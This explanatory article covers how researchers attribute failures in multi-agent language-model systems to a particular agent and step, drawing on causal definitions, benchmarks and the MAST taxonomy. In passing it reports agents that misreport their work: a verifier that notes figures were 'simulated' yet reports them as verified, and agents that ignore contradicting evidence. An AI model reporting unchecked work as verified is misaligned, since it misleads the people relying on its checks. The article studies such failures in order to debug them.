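# Attributing failures to individual agents in multi-agent language-model systems

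## What does it mean to attribute a multi-agent failure?

In a multi-agent language-model system, several language models work on one task, each with its own job, and send each other their results as messages. One may search the web, another may write code, and a third may check their work. When the system fails at a task, failure attribution means identifying which model caused the failure and at what point in the run. Developers need this information to repair the system, and they mostly get it by reading logs.

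Each member of the team is an agent, a language model with a role, instructions and usually some tools, which acts or sends messages in turn. The developer writes the instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before any other text. The tools are ordinary programs that the model can call, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. The instructions can be very short. In the sample code of Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), the researcher agent's full instructions are "You research. You do not do quantitative analysis." The coder agent gets one sentence about answering quantitative questions with code, plus a code interpreter. Both run on the same underlying model and differ only in their instructions and the coder's tool.

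Most such teams also have an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides the task, assigns parts to other agents and decides when to stop.

### Magentic-One

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a general-purpose team of five agents from Microsoft Research. An Orchestrator directs a WebSurfer, which operates a browser, a FileSurfer, which reads documents, a Coder, which writes programs, and a ComputerTerminal, which runs them and returns the output. The ComputerTerminal contains no language model. The Orchestrator cannot act on a web page itself. It sends the WebSurfer a request in plain English, and the WebSurfer turns the request into a single browser action, such as a click, then returns a screenshot and a written description. Fourney and colleagues compare this arrangement to technical support over the telephone.

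The Orchestrator works in two loops. In the outer loop, it writes what the paper calls a task ledger, which lists the facts given in the request, facts to look up, facts to derive, and educated guesses. It then writes a plan that assigns steps to particular agents. In each round of the inner loop, it answers five questions about whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction to give that agent. It also counts the rounds without progress, and when the count exceeds two, it returns to the outer loop and revises the plan. Every agent then clears its context, so it starts the new plan with only what the Orchestrator passes to it. The run ends when the Orchestrator determines that the task is complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts. It then reports a final answer or, if it has none,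 its best guess.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agent teams, has included a stable version of this design for Python and .NET since July 2026, and Microsoft's documentation traces it to Magentic-One. The developer supplies the specialists and caps the number of rounds, stalls and resets. The manager agent decides everything else while the system runs, so nobody specifies beforehand which agent should do what, and an investigator has no fixed sequence to compare a bad run against.

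A run fails when its final output doesn't pass a check. Fourney and colleagues define a task by an input, a desired output and an evaluation function that compares the desired output with the system's output. On GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps and several tools to answer, the function is string matching. For example, one question asks which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east, and an answer passes only if both names match. The function doesn't use the messages exchanged during the run, so its result applies to the team as a whole.

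The trace, also called the log, is the record of the run, including the messages. It numbers the steps in order, and each step is one message or action by one agent. A full trace contains each agent's inputs as well as its outputs.

### An invented run

In this invented trace, a user asks a system for a museum's ticket revenue in 2023. The museum had 400,000 visitors in 2023 and 500,000 in 2024, and each visitor paid €10, so the right answer is €4 million.

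1. The orchestrator asks the searcher for "the latest visitor figure" and drops the year.
2. The searcher returns 500,000, with a label saying that the figure is for 2024.
3. The analyst multiplies 500,000 by the ticket price and ignores the label.
4. The verifier, whose instructions tell it only to check arithmetic, approves.
5. The orchestrator submits €5 million as the revenue for 2023.

The evaluation function compares €5 million with €4 million and returns a failure. Someone who reads the trace backwards from the end finds little to object to. The orchestrator submitted a figure that the verifier had approved. The verifier was correct that 500,000 times 10 is 5 million. The searcher found what the orchestrator had requested and gave the year. The analyst is easier to criticise. How much easier depends on whether its inputs included the user's question, which contained "2023", and a trace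 that records only outputs doesn't show that.

### Why a wrong answer does not point to its source

In the museum trace, the year disappears at step 1, the number is wrong for the question from step 2 onwards, and the user sees nothing until step 5. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, treats this delay as the central difficulty of attribution: an error often does not show when it enters, and other agents have built on it by the time it surfaces. The initial error can be a false fact, a message to the wrong recipient or a bad tool call. The agent that delivers the wrong answer may have done nothing worse than rely on other agents' output.

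Real traces show the same pattern, including ignored labels like the "2024" in step 2. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude, a language model, read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems from beginning to end. Commonly, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, and the team then acted on it. In 68 runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure appeared, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on regardless. One verifier, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The exact counts deserve some caution because Wang and colleagues have no figures yet for how far human readers would agree with Claude.

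A conventional program that fails will often stop and print an error message with a line number, but agent teams usually give no such signal. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems and sorted their failures by type. About three quarters were silent, meaning the system finished and returned a plausible-looking response that left out something the task required or contained a wrong fact. Exceptions made up about 6 per cent of failures and timeouts about 2 per cent. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so a wrong figure of "€5 million" looks as plausible as the correct "€4 million".

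Even when a run has clearly failed, it can be hard to tell which agent caused the failure. Ma and colleagues describe runs in which one agent returned the correct answer, but a second agent, whose job was to revise the plan, kept rejecting it until time ran out. The timeout appears in the log but doesn't show which agent was responsible.

### Naming the agent and naming the step

People were diagnosing agent logs well before May 2025, when *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) first formally defined the task. The paper models a run as a sequence in which exactly one agent acts at each step $t$, with $Z = 1$ if the system fails and $Z = 0$ if it succeeds. For a run with $Z = 1$, the task is to find a pair $(i^*, t^*)$, where $t^*$ is the step of the decisive error and $i^*$ is the agent that made it. The decisive error is roughly the earliest mistake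 whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

That agent is the responsible agent, where "responsible" is a causal label with no moral or legal weight. The formulation assumes that agents act one at a time, but in some systems they work in parallel, which makes "earliest" less meaningful. It also attributes each failure to a single pair of agent and step, although a failure may have several interacting causes. Qi and colleagues note that the same notation could also represent several agents, several steps or a whole causal chain.

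To score a method, researchers need failed runs for which somebody has already labelled the responsible agent and the step. The method may be a judge, meaning a language model that reads a trace and names the responsible agent or step, or it may be something more elaborate. Either way the two standard measures are simple proportions. Over $N$ failed runs, with labels $(i_k, t_k)$ and predictions $(\hat{\imath}_k, \hat{t}_k)$,

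$$\text{agent accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{\imath}_k = i_k], \qquad \text{step accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{t}_k = t_k],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the method names the labelled agent. Step accuracy is the share in which it names exactly the labelled step. Zhang and colleagues add a lenient version of the second measure, which accepts any step within a set distance of the label.

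Suppose annotators have labelled the museum trace "orchestrator, step 1". One could argue for a different label, but scoring requires some label. Four possible answers score as follows against this label.

| Answer | Agent | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, step 1 | right | right | right |
| Orchestrator, step 5 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Searcher, step 2 | wrong | wrong | right |
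| Analyst, step 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

In the second row, a judge might blame the orchestrator because it submitted the wrong answer. The judge would get full marks for the agent but miss the real mistake, which was losing the year four steps earlier. This can happen because an agent usually acts more than once, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The confusion is mild in a five-step trace, but Zhang and colleagues collected Magentic-One logs of up to 130 steps. The Orchestrator issues an instruction every round, so naming only the agent may leave dozens of candidate steps. In the third row, the lenient measure instead rewards an answer that blames the wrong agent, because the searcher happened to act right after the orchestrator.

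How a study obtains the agent's name also matters a little. Zheng and colleagues take it from the predicted step, so a method that gets the step right also gets the agent right, and agent accuracy can never fall below step accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues show a judge the whole log at once, they ask for the name and step number separately, so the judge can answer "analyst, step 1" even if the analyst did not act at step 1.

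### What people want attribution for

Attribution is most commonly used for debugging. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which developers run the system on a benchmark, work out by hand which component caused the failures, change it and run the system again. The attribution determines what they change. If the fault in the museum trace lies at step 1, the developer should make the orchestrator pass on the user's whole question, and if it lies at step 3, instruct the analyst to compare dates. A developer who accepts "orchestrator, step 5" might add a final check of the answer before submission and leave the handover that lost the year unchanged. Developers at this stage generally have the correct answer, which makes the fault easier to find. Someone who knows that the answer is €4 million can work back to 400,000 visitors and notice that this number appears nowhere in the trace.

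Fourney and colleagues found manual inspection of Magentic-One's logs slow and laborious, so in 2024 they were already using GPT-4o to write a post-mortem of each log, aimed at identifying the root cause. They then grouped the post-mortems by theme to find recurring problems.

A diagnosis can also be given to the system that failed. In *AgenTracer* (2025), a model trained to attribute failures reads the failed trace without seeing the correct answer, and the system receives the model's written reasoning as feedback. The system can do little with "the analyst was wrong", but an explanation such as "the visitor figure is for 2024 and the question was about 2023" lets it look up the right figure. Mistaken diagnoses are probably also more dangerous in this use, because no developer reads them before the system acts on them.

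Investigators read the trace after something has gone wrong in use, and they often work outside the company that built the system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the information they need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools, and adds that they may have to reconstruct the incident. Suppose that a funder cut the museum's grant because of the €5 million figure. An investigator who read only the messages would see a verifier approve a wrong answer and might well investigate no further. The verifier's system prompt would show that its developers had told it to check only the arithmetic.

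## Which error counts as the decisive one?

"Orchestrator, step 1" is a natural label for the museum trace, but it depends on one definition of the decisive error. Researchers use several, and applying different definitions to the same trace can attribute the failure to different agents.

### The earliest correction that rescues the run

Zhang and colleagues write a run, or trajectory, as

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T),$$

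where $s_t$ is the state of the system at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the active agent's action. As before, $Z(\tau)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The pair $(i,t)$ stands for a mistake that agent $i$ makes at step $t$. To test whether the mistake mattered, they replace $a_t$ with a correct action $\tilde{a}_t$. This intervention, $\mathcal{I}_{(i,t)}$, produces a modified trajectory $\tau^{(i,t)}$, and the mistake is decisive if the modified run succeeds:

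$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\big(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\big).$$

This indicator is 1 if the mistake is decisive and 0 if it is not. A failed run can contain several decisive mistakes, in which case they take the earliest:

$$C(\tau)=\{(i,t) : \Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1\}, \qquad (i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t.$$

Correcting a step leaves everything before it unchanged, but the paper says only that the actions after it are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes every later action correct. Correcting the first mistake in any failed run would then make the run succeed, because nothing before it was wrong and everything after it is right by stipulation. The first mistake is therefore always decisive, and because the rule picks the earliest decisive error, it is always the answer. If the searcher in the museum example had first misspelled the museum's name,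 got no results and tried again with the right spelling, the typo would count on this reading as the decisive error behind the €5 million answer.

On a narrower reading, later agents only respond to the corrected step. If the searcher returns 400,000, the analyst multiplies 400,000. The typo is then harmless, because correcting it doesn't restore the lost year. Zhang and colleagues probably intended this reading, since they say that not every mistake in a run leads to failure.

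Later papers differ on what happens after the error is corrected. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) keeps the generous assumption that the rest of the run will "unfold correctly". *Who Broke the System?* (2026) replaces one action with the ideal one and then simulates the remaining steps with the same agents, which can still make their usual mistakes. This test is much stricter, and some failed runs have no decisive step under it because no single correction makes them succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has the rest of the run "unfold accordingly", which could mean either approach.

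The annotators' labels can also differ from the formula's result. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to pick the agent first and, if several agents made mistakes, to choose the one whose mistake was "most serious", which isn't necessarily the earliest. An annotator could reasonably think it worse to ignore a label reading "2024" than to write a careless request, and so blame the analyst at step 3, whereas the formula gives the orchestrator at step 1.

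### The point after which failure is inevitable

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the paper that introduced the TraceElephant benchmark, use a different rule. They look for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. If $\tau_{\leq t}$ is the run up to and including step $t$, and $\tau'$ is a way of continuing it, then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau_{\leq t} \oplus \tau') = 1 \text{ for every feasible } \tau'\,\},$$

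where $\oplus$ joins the two pieces. The responsible agent is whichever agent acts at $t^*$.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which the two rules disagree. An agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that is meant to catch invented facts lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' earliest-correction rule, the agent that invented the fact is at fault, because correcting the invention would have rescued the run. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier acted. Both answers are useful to a developer, who can use them to find the source of the error and the check that should have stopped it.

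The word "every" is hard to take literally, however, because language models usually sample their output at random, and almost any sensible reply has some chance of appearing. At step 5 of the museum trace, the orchestrator could still have noticed the wrong year and ordered another search. If that counts as a feasible continuation, failure becomes inevitable only on submission, and $t^*$ will be at or near the end of most runs. The rule works better when an agent does something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

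Chen and colleagues treat an earlier error as recoverable if a later verifier or orchestrator is explicitly responsible for catching it. They state this condition in prose but leave it out of their formula, so annotators have to work out from the system's design which agent was responsible for each check.

Another option is to replace "every continuation" with a threshold. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), a paper about training one model on another's guidance, does this for individual errors. The teacher model continues several times from the error and several times from the point just before it, with the same remaining budget. The error is recoverable if at least half of the continuations from it succeed. It is irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter of them succeed and at least half of the continuations from the earlier point succeed. Anything else is ambiguous.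 The cut-offs are conventions, but other researchers can repeat the test.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, describes decisive errors that the agent corrects before completing the task. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, these errors would not be decisive, because $\Delta_{i,t}$ can equal 1 only in a failed run.

### Applying the rules to the museum trace

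Under the earliest-correction rule, the orchestrator is responsible at step 1. If it had requested the 2023 figure, the searcher would presumably have returned 400,000 and the analyst would have reached €4 million.

If any possible recovery counts, the inevitability rule places the decisive error with the orchestrator at step 5. If the label is step 1, a judge that gives this answer scores zero for the step, although it has correctly applied a published definition. If only assigned checks count, the decisive error is at step 1, because the verifier's instructions cover only arithmetic and no other agent is explicitly assigned to catch a lost year. (Using figures for the right year is arguably part of an analyst's job, which would make it step 3.) If one sentence in the verifier's system prompt were changed to require checking the answer against the user's question, and the verifier still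 approved the figure, the decisive error would be the verifier's at step 4, even though every message in the trace would be the same.

A developer might care less about either rule and want the step that takes the least work to repair. *DCFA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing failures through a graph of dependencies, treats the earliest decisive error as the most actionable place for a repair. In the museum trace, the earliest decisive error is not the easiest step to repair if work is measured by the number of messages the team has to redo. A correction at step 1 means redoing five messages. A correction at step 2, where the searcher could have listed the figures for both years, means redoing only four, provided that the analyst knows which year to use. From step 3 onwards, somebody has to order a new search, which brings the number back to five or more. The easiest repair is therefore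 at the searcher, even though it did exactly what the orchestrator asked. A different measure of work, such as the number of prompts to edit, would change the answer.

| Rule | Agent and step |
|---|---|
| Earliest correction that rescues the run | orchestrator, step 1 |
| Failure inevitable, counting any possible recovery | orchestrator, step 5 |
| Failure inevitable, counting only assigned checks | orchestrator, step 1 |
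| The same, if the verifier must check against the question | verifier, step 4 |
| Fewest messages to produce again | searcher, step 2 |

### How much each step changed the chance of success

All of these rules force a yes-or-no answer onto something that is really a matter of degree. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) instead measures how much each step reduced the chance of success. Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, and let $V(h_t)$ be the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes from there with its remaining budget of steps. The drop at step $t$ is

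$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

In a failed run the final value is zero, so the drops add up to the initial chance of success, $V(h_0)$. Dividing each drop by that total gives every step a share of responsibility, and the shares sum to one. A negative share marks a partial recovery. The paper defines these shares for a single agent, but the arithmetic is the same for a team.

With invented probabilities, the museum trace might look like this:

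| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | | |
| 1. Orchestrator drops the year | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 2. Searcher returns the figure, labelled 2024 | 0.44 | −0.04 | −5% |
| 3. Analyst ignores the label | 0.08 | 0.36 | 45% |
| 4. Verifier approves the arithmetic | 0.08 | 0 | 0% |
| 5. Orchestrator submits | 0 | 0.08 | 10% |

The searcher's label slightly improves the odds, since it gives later agents a chance to notice the problem. The verifier doesn't change the odds, because its instructions meant it would always approve. This account seems fairer than naming a single agent and step.

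The result still depends on these particular agents, though. If a stronger model that almost always notices labels replaces the analyst, the orchestrator's omission hardly lowers the chance of success. If the stronger analyst then ignores the label, nearly all the responsibility falls on it. An agent's share of the responsibility for its error therefore grows with its usual reliability. That is sensible for a developer deciding where to restart a run, but it would be an odd way to compare agents from different suppliers.

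Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, also works with probabilities, but redraws an action from the same model instead of replacing it with a correct one. Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant first step can seem to matter when the improvement comes from redrawing a later, important step. Shah therefore names the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome. After that step the run is effectively committed to failure, so this rule closely resembles Chen and colleagues' rule.

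### Two errors that are each enough

Suppose that the orchestrator drops the year and the analyst also uses a ticket price of €12 instead of €10. Correcting only the year gives €4.8 million, and correcting only the price gives €5 million. Both answers are wrong, so under the strict test in *Who Broke the System?*, no agent is responsible. Under Zhang and colleagues' generous clause, the orchestrator is responsible, but only because the clause implicitly corrects the analyst's price as well.

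Philosophers have long worked on this problem. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, when one match would be enough to burn it down. The forest would have burned without either one of the matches, as long as the other was dropped, so neither match counts as a cause under a simple "but for" test. Their definition allows the test to be applied under a changed circumstance, called a contingency. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first match is a cause, and by symmetry so is the second. A further condition rules out contingencies that interfere with the process by which the cause actually produced the outcome. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) revises the definition so that, in cases like this, each match is only part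 of a cause, because both have to change before the outcome does.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use the contingencies to define a degree of responsibility. If at least $k$ other things must change before the outcome depends on an agent's action, the agent's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$. Each voter for the winner in a 6–5 election has degree 1. In an 11–0 victory, five other votes must change before one vote matters, so each voter has degree 1/6. In the museum example, one other error must be removed before the outcome depends on either agent's error, so the orchestrator and the analyst each have degree 1/2.

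Unlike shares, these degrees don't have to add up to 1. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the measure doesn't behave like a probability. If a report gives two agents 1/2 each, each agent is not necessarily responsible for half of the failure.

When agents work in parallel, the decisive error can depend on timing. Two searchers might both return a wrong figure, with an analyst using whichever arrives first. Halpern and Pearl analyse the same structure with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first, so she broke it, but a causal model can show this only if it includes a variable for whose rock hit. Similarly, without a record of which figure the analyst used, a reader cannot tell which searcher caused the failure.

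### Two errors that fail only together

The opposite case is probably more common in systems with checks. An analyst makes an error, a verifier misses it, and the run would have succeeded if either had done its job. Both agents pass the "but for" test, and both have a Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility of 1.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, ran a team with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier on school mathematics problems, with some injected faults. In 138 of 145 failed runs (95 per cent), a solver and the aggregator were joint causes. This number depends heavily on the set-up, because the aggregator had a declared duty that would have prevented nearly every failure. Du and Chen also found that changing the standard of duty, with the causal facts fixed, reversed the finding of culpability in about 70 per cent of cases. The result shows how easily a single label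 can leave out a joint cause, but not that 95 per cent of agent failures in general have joint causes.

Researchers have used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, to divide responsibility between interacting steps. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines it with causal inference, and Shah estimates it by re-running agents.

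Suppose the analyst uses the wrong year in 40 per cent of runs, and a verifier with better instructions misses that error 20 per cent of the time. In one failed run, the analyst used the wrong year and the verifier missed it. If we keep some of the actions from that run and redraw the others, the chance of failure is as follows.

| Actions kept from the failed run | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
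| Analyst's error only | 0.20 |
| Verifier's approval only | 0.40 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The two errors together raise the chance of failure by 0.92. With the other agent's error held in place, the analyst's effect is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 and the verifier's is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. These add up to 1.40, so the method counts some of the responsibility twice. Redrawing the other agent's action instead gives effects of 0.12 and 0.32, which add up to 0.44, less than the combined effect of 0.92.

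The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the errors could enter:

$$\phi_{\text{analyst}} = \tfrac12\big[(0.20-0.08)+(1-0.40)\big]=0.36,$$
$$\phi_{\text{verifier}} = \tfrac12\big[(0.40-0.08)+(1-0.20)\big]=0.56.$$

The total is now 0.92, as it should be. The verifier's share is larger because its lapse was the less likely of the two. Using step-by-step drops in the chance of success would raise the verifier's share of the responsibility from 61 to 87 per cent. These drops follow only the order in which things happened, with the chance falling from 0.92 to 0.80 at the analyst's error and from 0.80 to 0 at the verifier's.

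Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step run in which failure required two particular steps to go wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for the third, against an exact total of 0.91. This confirms that the estimator works when the causal structure is known, but not that the Shapley value is the right notion of responsibility. Du and Chen object that the Shapley value doesn't account for what each agent was supposed to do.

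### When nobody does anything wrong

Sometimes a run fails because of a step that no agent took. Suppose every message in the trace is accurate, but the orchestrator ends the run after the searcher reports finding no visitor figure, when one more query would have found it.

Halpern and Pearl accept omissions as causes. If a doctor forgets to treat a patient, the missing treatment is a cause of the patient's continued illness. If 99 other doctors at the hospital could also have treated the patient, and the model includes their actions, their inaction is a cause too. Analysts usually leave those doctors out of the model because the patient wasn't theirs, but that is a judgement about duty, which the causal analysis cannot supply. The same problem arises in an agent team, where the analyst and the verifier could also have suggested another search. Du and Chen therefore register duties in advance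 and treat a required but missing message as a separate variable.

Benchmarks label a numbered step as the decisive error, so they need a convention for choosing it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) covers runs in which an omission is labeled at the point where the agent gives up. Telling a judge about this convention raised its accuracy to 0.85 on one set of runs and 0.31 on another, and did not lower it on any set. Most of the judge's mistakes on these runs came from using a different definition of "decisive", not from failing to follow the run.

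Omissions can also lead judges to blame innocent agents. Du and Chen simulated 74 accidents in which a machine struck a maintenance worker because nobody had issued the required halt. Judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs unless the list of candidates included the one that should have issued the halt.

### Several attempts in one run

Many systems make a new plan when the old one fails, so one trace can contain several attempts at the same task. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Magentic-One run with four attempts. In the first, the agents tried to find a web page by scrolling, and in the second they used a calendar. Each attempt had its own possible points of error.

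When a run consists of several attempts at a task, the earliest-correction rule tends to select an error in the first attempt, because the run would have ended if that attempt had succeeded. The inevitability rule tends to select an error in the last attempt, because after any earlier failure the next attempt could still succeed. Errors in the middle attempts are therefore rarely selected under either rule, however serious they are.

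Ma, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs that Zhang and colleagues had labelled and considered the labels uncertain in 14. Nine of the 14 contained several attempts. In five, agents shared the fault. For example, the Orchestrator told the WebSurfer to click a control that didn't exist, and the WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. The reviewers conclude that naming a single step is often "ill-posed", and they look for a suspect step in each attempt.

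Other papers attribute a failure to a set of steps instead of a single one. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) looks for every step that was wrong when the agent took it, went uncorrected and contributed to the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls for a set of steps with a reason for each, because the verdict can depend on what the reader thinks the agents should have done. A reader who expects a web search first will fault a different step from one who would accept starting with code. Sets are harder to score and give a developer more to check, but they don't hide cases where several errors caused the failure together.

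### What the agent could have known

None of these definitions depends on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge separately by distinguishing blame from responsibility. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the responsibility each should have expected to bear, given what he knew.

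The museum's analyst is in a similar position. If it had asked for the 2023 figure, the run would have succeeded, so its degree of responsibility is 1. But if its input contained only the visitor figure and the ticket price, and given that input there was a one-in-ten chance that the user wanted a different year, its blame is about 0.1. If its input included the user's question, its blame is 1. The analyst's message is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a full trace.

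## What kinds of failure do multi-agent traces show?

The museum run goes wrong because of a dropped year, an ignored label and a check that covers only arithmetic. To see how often other systems fail in similar ways, researchers need to sort many runs under the same headings. Many researchers use the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. "Misalignment" here means poor coordination between agents, not a problem with an agent's values.

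### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

Experts first read about 150 traces without a fixed list of failures. They noted what went wrong, grouped similar notes and compared each new trace with the existing groups. Three annotators then labelled traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the failure definitions over several rounds. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 on 15 traces.

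Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters because most modes are absent from most traces. If two annotators each ticked a mode at random in 10 per cent of traces, they would still agree 82 per cent of the time, but kappa would be zero.

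Agreement of 0.88 is high, but it comes from a small sample and from annotators who had already debated and settled the definitions. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators sorted 536 failed runs into four categories based on MAST, and their agreement on each run's main category was only 0.62. Choosing one main category is probably harder than ticking every mode that applies, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but 0.88 shouldn't be taken as typical.

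Reading traces by hand is slow, so Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to label the larger collection of more than 1,600 traces. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, which covers 1,242 of the labelled traces, reports a kappa of 0.77 for o1's agreement with human experts. For each trace, o1 marked each of the 14 modes as present or absent. These labels apply to the whole trace and don't identify an agent or a step.

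The traces come from seven frameworks. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. HyperAgent repairs code, AG2 mostly solves math problems in these traces, and the AppWorld team operates simulated phone apps. OpenManus and Magentic-One are general-purpose teams.

### The 14 modes

The latest version of MAST has the following shares.

| Category | Mode | What happens | Share of labels |
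|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent does another agent's job | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent repeats finished work without need | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses earlier context | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
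| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue starts again for no good reason | 2.2% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when a request is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent has relevant information and doesn't pass it on | 0.8% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent sent | 1.9% |
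| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run stops before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check leaves something out | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

System design accounts for 44.2 per cent of the labels, inter-agent misalignment for 32.3 per cent and task verification for 23.5 per cent. One trace can have several labels, so the 9.1 per cent for incorrect verification is a share of labels, not of runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 per cent from an earlier version of MAST, in which the categories had the same order but inter-agent misalignment was nearly five points higher.

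Step repetition is the most common mode. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026), which re-annotated 1,048 of the MAST traces along with 780 others, describes a Magentic-One FileSurfer that kept returning the first page of a PDF when the relevant pages came later. It also describes an orchestrator that restarted the search without noticing that another agent had already reached the right web page. The second case is close to the third most common mode, in which agents carry on because they don't recognise that they have what they need.

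In Cemri and colleagues' example of a broken task requirement, a user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts standard notation, such as "Qd4", but the team built one that takes pairs of board coordinates. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, found a reasoning–action mismatch in the model Kimi-K2, which often worked out the correct next step but then ran a redundant or irrelevant command.

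Reasoning–action mismatch makes up about 40 per cent of the labels under inter-agent misalignment, yet it can occur in an agent working alone. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input clearly require a second agent, but together they account for less than 3 per cent of all labels. Withholding may be undercounted, since a reader can spot it only if the trace records what the agent knew. Even so, inter-agent misalignment's 32.3 per cent share of labels is not the share of failures that better communication would prevent.

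The label "system design" has a similar problem. An agent may repeat a step because the developer gave it no stopping rule or because the underlying model is weak. The trace looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an experiment, such as the design changes that Cemri and colleagues tried.

### Newer models and other systems

The MAST shares are based on models from 2024 and early 2025. All 1,048 traces that Huang and colleagues reused came from runs using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or both. Researchers have since applied the taxonomy to newer models, but mostly in quite different systems.

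Sebin and colleagues labelled 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which an agent diagnoses faults in computer infrastructure. Failed runs contained on average 2.6 different failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini-3-Flash never lost its conversation history, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 24 per cent of traces. How often some failure modes occur therefore probably depends a great deal on the model. But each run used a single agent, so the results can't show how newer models coordinate.

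*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same three models on the same benchmark. It presents a list of failure shares for its own runs that matches MAST's table, including 44.2 per cent for system design. The list can't be an independent replication because, among other reasons, it puts "ignored other agent's input" at 1.9 per cent in a set-up with no other agent. The paper's separate comparison of failed and successful runs is much more useful.

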